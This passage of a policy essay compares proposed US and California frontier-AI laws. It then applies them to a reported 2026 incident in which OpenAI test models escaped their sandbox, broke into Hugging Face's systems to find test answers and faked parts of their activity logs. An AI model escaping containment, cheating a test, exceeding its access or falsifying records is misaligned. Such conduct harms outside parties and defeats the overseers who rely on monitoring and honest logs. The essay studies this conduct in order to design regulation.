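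Badly designed incentives for private regulators can also make the scheme fail. In *Both Eyes Open* (2023), Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and The Anh Han modelled these incentives and found that rewarding regulators only for catching unsafe behaviour discourages them from developing better methods. They recommended rewarding a regulator unless it misses a danger it should have detected.

### What the FRONTIER Act would do

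The July text of the FRONTIER Act combines most of these ideas. Every developer of a model above 10²⁶ operations would have to publish a report on each new model and tell the Commerce Department about any critical safety incident within 72 hours. Large developers would also have to publish a safety framework, follow it and hire an outside auditor every year. A developer counts as large if it has spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years and earned more than $50 million in revenue, so the start-up with $3 billion and no sales would still not qualify. A new under secretary for AI security could raise these thresholds but not lower them, although cheaper training is a reason to lower the first one.

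The disclosure duties are stronger than California's in two ways. The government would receive unredacted copies of published documents, and the $1 million fine would apply separately to each day of a violation, so a developer that saved $60 million by breaking a promise would lose the saving after 60 days.

Under the bill, an annual auditor would check whether a large developer had followed its own framework. The few "very large" developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to retain a licensed verifier to judge whether the framework was good enough. To get a licence, a verifier would have to submit its planned benchmarks and methods, and the under secretary would have to find them adequate. This arrangement is close to the market Hadfield and Clark describe.

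The verifier would test whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model could pass even if its developer had refused a precaution that costs far less than the harm it would prevent. For example, a model with a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe carries $10 billion of expected harm, so it would pass if its expected benefits were $20 billion. It would still pass if the developer had refused to spend $60 million on a precaution that would have halved the risk, preventing $5 billion of expected harm. The under secretary would also set minimum requirements for frameworks and could make them stricter than this test.

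A verifier would report to the government and the developer simultaneously, at least every six months. The developer would then have 14 days to describe how it would act on any recommendations, and the verifier would have another seven to judge whether that response was adequate. The bill provides for fines if a developer fails to reply or misleads the government, but not clearly if it replies that it disagrees and will carry on. The developer would have to publish a redacted copy of the critical report, which could embarrass it and help a future plaintiff, but the bill offers few intermediate sanctions.

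The secretary of commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order could last 45 days and, in an emergency, take effect without notice. A final order could last 90 days and be renewed. Violating either order would carry a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to ten years. A model that failed the verifier's test but posed no imminent danger could stay on the market.

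No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. If the administration does block releases informally, as ARI alleged, the bill would force it to give written reasons and defend them at a hearing.

Developers would remain as liable for harm as they are now, but victims could sue a licensed verifier only over death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct. A verifier's incentive to be careful would have to come from the risk of losing its licence instead. The under secretary would have to revoke the licence if a model the verifier had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient fix. This rule rewards vigilance, but it may also encourage verifiers to recommend every fix they can think of.

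The developer would choose the auditor, as in the old Gujarat system. But the under secretary could order an extra assessment to reproduce the auditor's findings, much like the repeated measurements in the experiment. Whether auditors told the truth might depend on how often the government used that power.

### The other packages

The FRONTIER Act grew out of a much broader proposal from the same two lead sponsors, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. Its *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, from Trahan's office, describes similar duties to publish and to report incidents for developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Licensed verifiers would check whether a developer complied with the framework and whether the framework was adequate, and they would be immune from claims over models they had audited. The draft gave officials no power to stop a model.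 It also protected whistleblowers, which the FRONTIER Act's July text doesn't, and authorised $100 million a year for the federal testing centre, ten times its current funding.

In October, Politico published a confidential copy of Anthropic's draft bill, which the company had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), evaluators would not have needed a licence, and the government could have blocked a model only by proving in court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress.

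Six weeks later, Anthropic's chief executive published a much tougher plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which set out five principles for legislation. Developers would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and outside evaluators would work inside each company. Developers would have to wait before using a much more capable model to help build its successors, and there would be a limit on how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

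Amodei's five principles would let the government block training as well as release if the risk was "unacceptable", according to Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. Amodei asked for a defined administrative procedure to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, described this power as close to a licence to train. It is far broader than the power in the FRONTIER Act, because officials wouldn't have to show that the danger was imminent. The plan also still needs to define "unacceptable" risk.

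California's AB 1, which Assembly Member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced on 7 December, would require companies to have evaluators working inside them. Mowshowitz summarised it as SB 53 with embedded evaluators and real enforcement. The bill would keep SB 53's system of published frameworks and reports, lower the computing threshold to 10²⁵ operations and treat recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk.

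| | Who checks | Who can stop a model | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| **FRONTIER Act**, July text | An annual auditor, plus a licensed verifier for the largest developers | Secretary of commerce, if the risk is imminent | Overrides those on transparency, audits and incident reports |
| **Great American AI Act**, June draft | A licensed verifier | Nobody | Overrides those aimed at AI development, for three years |
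| **Anthropic's leaked bill**, October | Unlicensed evaluators | The government, by proving imminent risk in court | Overrides some |
| **Amodei's plan**, November | Agencies or licensed testers, plus embedded evaluators | The government, if the risk is unacceptable | Leaves states free to go further in most areas |
| **AB 1**, December | Embedded evaluators | The bill has an emergency shutdown section | Is itself a state law |

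An embedded evaluator can see things an annual auditor can't. If engineers switch off a monitoring system in July and restore it in September, an auditor who arrives in January may find everything in order. Amodei's model is bank supervision, in which government examiners work inside the largest banks. The political scientist Dave Karpf objected, in the newsletter *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), that bank supervisors are effective only because serious government penalties back them. That was a fair criticism of Anthropic's voluntary arrangement, though the November plan adds some of the missing penalties.

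Even examiners with legal powers can fail. In 2010, federal examiners at Wells Fargo learned of about 700 whistleblower complaints linked to the bank's sales targets. A 2017 review by their own agency found that they had not followed up properly. Staff kept opening unrequested accounts for customers until 2016, when regulators fined the bank $185 million.

Amodei would leave liability rules unchanged and based on fault, so his plan does not move towards the strict liability that Weil proposes. In a passage quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he argues that complying with a safety law shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits, and that liability isn't enough by itself. Shavell's analysis supports both points.

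### Whether states may go further

Supporters of preemption argue that a company can't sensibly follow fifty sets of rules. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute on Senator Maria Cantwell's proposed framework, Londono (2026) argued that a federal law must override state laws to do any good, because a patchwork is costly and confusing. In a statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, the FRONTIER Act's sponsors also promise developers "a single, clear national standard".

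The patchwork of state laws has put little burden on frontier developers so far, because the three laws share a template and one framework can satisfy all of them. A developer that reports every incident within 72 hours meets each state's usual deadline. The argument against the patchwork will become stronger if California requires evaluators inside companies, Illinois requires annual auditors, and a third state requires something else.

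Opponents reply that states have passed laws while Congress hasn't, and that a weak federal law could replace stronger state ones for years. The Great American AI Act draft would have overridden any state law aimed at AI development. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that Trahan had already faced significant pushback over the idea. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *US Federal*. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favours the FRONTIER Act, acknowledged that the earlier draft drew substantial criticism over preemption.

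The FRONTIER Act's version is narrower but has no end date. It would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in its three areas. The word "new" could lead to a lawsuit over SB 53, because that law's obligations are already in force but the bill's summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists it as a target.

In California, the narrower clause would displace AB 1's evaluators, because it covers state requirements to give outsiders access to models and records for an assessment. Oddly, it would apparently leave in place a more drastic measure, a limit on computing power for research like the one in SB 27, because such a limit isn't about transparency, audits or incidents. States could also still make developers strictly liable for catastrophes.

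Amodei now wants a federal law mainly to set a minimum that states can exceed. Anthropic's leaked bill would have overridden some state laws, though the company later called its wording "not precise enough". A federal minimum protects the public better while nobody knows which rules work, because states can make up for a weak federal law. But it gives companies less certainty, which is the main benefit of preemption for them. Letting a federal audit satisfy any state that requires an equivalent one would give them some of that certainty, and the three existing state laws already allow this.

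### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The accusation is that a leading company is asking for rules that will keep others from catching up. The proposals had met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, according to Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026) in the conservative National Review.

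Karpf distrusts Amodei for a different reason. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), an essay about Amodei's earlier plan from September, Karpf agreed that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares, and denied that the industry could restrain itself. Sacks wants less regulation than Amodei does, whereas Karpf wants the government to regulate without taking instructions from the industry.

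The compliance burden is weak evidence for Sacks's charge. The FRONTIER Act's heaviest duties apply only above $10 billion of spending, and the main restrictions in AB 1 and SB 27 apply only to frontier companies. A waiting period or a limit on capabilities is more suspicious, because the leader may stay in the lead for longer if every company has to slow down together. This is a reason to have someone other than the leader choose the limits, and Amodei would have a qualified public agency do so.

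OpenAI has moved in the same direction but given less detail. On the day Amodei's plan appeared, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how capable AI becomes. Parekh noted that they named no government role or means of enforcement. Individual employees have gone further than their companies. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI supported AB 1, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called it urgent and hoped that Google would support it. Among the safety groups, Encode is co-sponsoring AB 1 with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. Lifland and colleagues also support the bill, though they are more excited about SB 27.

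A more likely form of capture would happen after a law passed. The verifiers would have perhaps five very large clients, and their staff would know that those clients paid the best salaries in the field. Ayres and Braithwaite's remedy was to give an outsider the regulator's information and its power to act. The FRONTIER Act partly does this by letting state attorneys general opt in to receive incident and verification reports and to sue over violations. A state that had lost its own audit law could then at least enforce the federal one when the federal government chose not to.

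## One incident under each instrument

In July 2026, OpenAI models, without being told to, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The breach alarmed the industry but did limited damage, so it shows how each instrument applies to a warning rather than a catastrophe.

### What happened

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, before anyone outside OpenAI knew whose models were responsible. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said that an autonomous AI system had reached some internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no sign that the system had altered the public models on its site, and it reported the attack to the police.

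On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were behind the intrusion. OpenAI had been testing how well they could hack, with their usual safeguards reduced, and they had gone to Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available to the public, and a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, fills in the dates:

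- **Late May.** An internal team noticed models communicating without permission and reaching the internet.
- **5 July.** OpenAI opened a security incident after the models' activity caused an outage. The people in charge didn't grasp what the earlier signs meant, and testing soon resumed.
- **11 July.** The models got into Hugging Face's servers.
- **19 July.** An alert at OpenAI led staff to start stopping the tests. They connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day.

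Most of these dates depend on OpenAI's own account. A single case also can't show how often models escape, or whether the fear of lawsuits and bad publicity has prevented other incidents. This incident became known because the victim noticed it, and unnoticed incidents may be quite different. It is also easy to design a rule that would have prevented an accident once everyone understands how it happened.

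### Whether OpenAI had to report it

Only California's SB 53 was in force. The New York State Senate's text and the Illinois law use the same definition of a critical safety incident as SB 53. It has four categories, quoted here from AGORA's copy of SB 53.

| Category | Did the breach qualify? |
|---|---|
| Tampering with or theft of a model's weights "that results in death or bodily injury" | No, because it injured nobody |
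| "Harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk" | No, because that means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage |
| "Loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury" | No, because it injured nobody |
| A model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get round its controls or monitoring | Doubtful, because further conditions apply |

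The deception category is the only one that doesn't require actual harm, but the deception must happen outside a test "designed to elicit this behavior" and show "materially increased catastrophic risk". *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) found every part of this uncertain. In July, outsiders didn't know whether the models had tried to hide what they were doing. The risk condition looked hardest to meet, since the breach had cost little and hurt nobody.

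The exception for tests is narrower than some reports suggested. It arguably didn't apply here, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not to make its models deceive it. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* said that the law excludes this kind of evaluation.

At a California legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said the incident "did not meet the threshold", according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). He didn't say which condition it failed. The background paper for the hearing, the California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), described the reporting duty as covering only death, injury and more than $1 billion in damage. It left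 out deception, the one category that might have applied, although the Assembly's analysis of the bill a year earlier had listed all four categories.

Evidence published after the hearing strengthens the case for reporting. The evaluation group METR found that the models had faked parts of their activity logs, as Pho reported in Mission Local, and OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". A lawyer could use the faked logs to argue deception and OpenAI's statement to argue increased risk, but this is an inference, and no court has ruled on it. The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 wasn't meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

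A compulsory report would have added little to what OpenAI published anyway. Such a report must give only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use. It would also have been confidential. If the 15-day deadline ran from 20 July, when OpenAI made the connection, the report would have been due on 4 August, two weeks after the public announcement.

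An earlier reporting trigger could have made more difference. If the law had covered any unauthorised escape from a test environment, the company would have had to report the signs that staff saw in late May by mid-June, about a month before the break-in. Arnold and Llerena recommend a similar rule, which would require reports of events that are unexpected, that reveal advanced abilities in fields such as hacking, or that expose a security failure. A company could send a brief notice first and the details once it had dealt with the emergency.

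A wider duty would produce more reports, but probably not too many to handle. California alleges that OpenAI told its investigators of more than 80 losses of control during testing, and a state office could read 80 short reports. Acting on them is harder because SB 53 gives officials no power to stop a test, so in June they could only have asked OpenAI to be careful. The definition would also need to cover more than frontier models, since an Anthropic employee told the hearing that one of the models in that company's incidents was not a frontier model.

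### What OpenAI disclosed voluntarily

OpenAI announced its role one day after making the connection, faster than any of the three state laws would have required. But Hugging Face had already published its account and called the police, so staying silent would have been a large risk for OpenAI. It may have been less forthcoming when no victim had spoken up. In September, Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the May hijacking of a German website, which the company hadn't disclosed, according to Mission Local.

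OpenAI released the details more slowly. Three days after the announcement, it promised a technical report but gave no date (Fortune, 2026). When Hugging Face published a 23-page account later that month, OpenAI added seven bullet points to its original post, according to another Fortune article (2026). The full report took 36 days, which isn't outrageous given that OpenAI said it had to review billions of the models' actions, but lawmakers had to hold their hearing without it. OpenAI's witness declined to give the incident a legal classification until the investigation was finished.

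The announcement had the benefit of prompting Anthropic to review about 141,000 of its own test logs, which no law had required. Anthropic found three cases in which its models had got into real organisations' systems. Meta disclosed an incident too. Other developers' silence doesn't mean their models had no similar incidents, as KQED pointed out in July, because those developers may not have looked.

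Voluntary government testing would probably have missed the danger, because the White House's framework covers reviews of models before release, according to Tech Policy Press (2026), and OpenAI had no plans to release the prototype. This too is an inference, since the framework's text is secret.

### What Hugging Face could recover

This would be an easy case for an AI lawsuit, because everyone knows whose models did the damage, no one else's crime came between OpenAI and the harm, and OpenAI can afford to pay. The family in the hospital example had only the last of these advantages, a defendant able to pay.

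Hugging Face would also have good evidence of negligence. OpenAI has admitted that it didn't run its monitoring software, which reads a model's reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, on these tests. It says its current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the models got into Hugging Face. OpenAI improved that version with hindsight, so the one it had in July might have done worse. The admission would still help Hugging Face argue that OpenAI's carelessness caused the breach. Other developers may conclude that it is safer to publish less.

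The damages would be small, however. Hugging Face rebuilt servers, replaced credentials and hired outside investigators. Suppose this cost $5 million. Hugging Face might not recover even that, because courts in many American states limit negligence claims for purely financial losses. Suppose also that the breach revealed a one-in-10,000 chance that similar behaviour would cause a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm would be $100 million, or 20 times the damages. Weil's punitive damages are meant for this situation, but under existing law Hugging Face would probably have to show that OpenAI had been reckless.

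An article in Tech Policy Press (2026) compared the incident to blasting and nuclear waste, which carry strict liability. Strict liability would make the lawsuit easier to win but would not increase the damages.

Hugging Face may also prefer not to sue. As a hosting company, it has commercial reasons to stay on good terms with a leading developer. OpenAI has given it access to models reserved for vetted security teams, and Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, publicly thanked OpenAI for its collaboration. If Hugging Face does not sue, liability will have cost OpenAI nothing, despite the unusually strong case against it.

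Criminal law offers little more. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told KQED that the same intrusion by a foreign state would probably be a crime under the main American hacking law, but that the law's requirement of intent is an obstacle in this case. At the August hearing, Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan asked who should be liable when no human directs an attack. The two companies' witnesses didn't answer, saying policy wasn't their area.

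### Whether a safety standard would have fitted

No American frontier AI law specified how OpenAI had to contain a model under test. On containment, SB 53 required the company only to follow its own framework. If OpenAI had promised safeguards for these tests in that framework and not applied them, it could have broken the law even if it had nothing to report. The attorney general's November lawsuit relies on other laws.

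If a legislature had written a containment rule in July 2025, the obvious version would have allowed companies to test hacking abilities only in an environment without direct internet access. Anthropic's three cases would have broken this rule, because an outside contractor had made the simple mistake of leaving an internet connection open. OpenAI's test would have complied, although its failure was more alarming because the models got out of an environment that had no direct access.

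A performance standard might have required the environment to withstand an attempt to escape. But OpenAI says it had tested and validated the environment, and the models exploited flaws that were unknown at the time. If the models are better at finding flaws than the people checking the environment, passing the test is only weak evidence that the environment is secure.

A rule that required developers to monitor models during tests, and to stop any that misbehaved, would have fitted the incident much better, because it doesn't depend on predicting how a model will escape. It would also have been practical, since OpenAI was already monitoring many of its training runs and most of its staff's use of coding agents. Lawmakers in 2025 might not have thought of requiring this, but they had considered the risk, because SB 53 mentions models that circumvent oversight.

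Monitoring also works only if someone has the authority to act on an alert. In late May, OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble, but the tests continued. The company now expects staff to pause any activity that triggers one of its most severe alerts unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A management-based rule could require every developer to have such a procedure and let each choose its own time limit.

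Senator Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident. That is plausible for the bill's reporting requirement, which would have applied when a model acting on its own demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, even if it had hurt nobody. The bill's best-known requirement, that developers be able to shut their models down, would have added little. OpenAI could already stop its own tests and began to do so on the day of the alert, but for weeks before that it hadn't understood that it needed to.

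### What an outside evaluator could have seen

METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research investigated the models' behaviour after the breach, at OpenAI's invitation. According to Mission Local, about 1,200 of the agents running in OpenAI's tests found the channel they used to communicate, and 700 joined the attack.

The investigators could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although the warning signs had begun in May. They also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of its security failures or how well it had responded. OpenAI's witness had assured the August hearing that the company wasn't marking its own homework. Outsiders did carry out the investigation, but OpenAI chose which questions they would examine.

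The unauthorised activity went on for about two months before the break-in, so an annual auditor visiting at a random time would have had about a one-in-six chance of being there while it was happening. But the gap in monitoring extended beyond those two months, and an auditor might have found it on an earlier visit. An audit like the one Illinois will require would have had to mention the gap only if OpenAI's framework had promised to monitor such tests.

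An evaluator working inside OpenAI with access to internal incident reports might have seen the signs in late May. Access alone wouldn't have been enough, because OpenAI's own employees saw the signs, and the people who handled the July outage still didn't understand them. The evaluator would also have needed the right to go to OpenAI's leaders or the government.

An earlier draft of California's SB 53 included audits, but they wouldn't have begun until 2030, according to the State Assembly's analysis. The delay was meant to give the auditing industry time to grow. SB 1047's annual audits would have started in 2026.

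### OpenAI's request to change the law

On 21 August OpenAI said that SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). It wanted the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents and strengthen security throughout development. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reported that OpenAI defined such incidents narrowly, as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information.

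That definition fits the Hugging Face breach but fits the signs from late May less well, because most of what OpenAI has described from that period happened inside its own systems. The duty to monitor might have stopped the models in time, but the definition might still not have required a report until after the break-in.

The request arrived in the last days of California's legislative session, probably too late for lawmakers to act on it. They have another chance with AB 1, the December bill that would add embedded evaluators to SB 53.

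Many people doubted OpenAI's motives. It had opposed SB 1047, and it didn't support SB 53 until Newsom had signed it. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, warned that the new duties could form a "moat" around established developers, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. OpenAI had made much the same argument against state rules in 2025, when it told Newsom that early-stage companies often couldn't absorb compliance costs that large firms could. Kimura also thought the protections might be necessary, and saw no contradiction between that and his warning.

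The safeguards do impose a burden, since OpenAI says its new ones have delayed its research. But on 3 August, 18 days before OpenAI's request, Hugging Face's chief executive called for compulsory disclosure of hacks by AI agents, and his company has no lead in frontier models to protect. The usual exemption for smaller developers would also help start-ups.

By 26 August OpenAI required monitoring of its own training runs and tests whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol could use software tools. The amendment would therefore cost OpenAI little extra, while its rivals would have to adopt the same monitoring. That would benefit OpenAI commercially, but it would also protect the next company in Hugging Face's position from a developer that hadn't yet had a similar incident.
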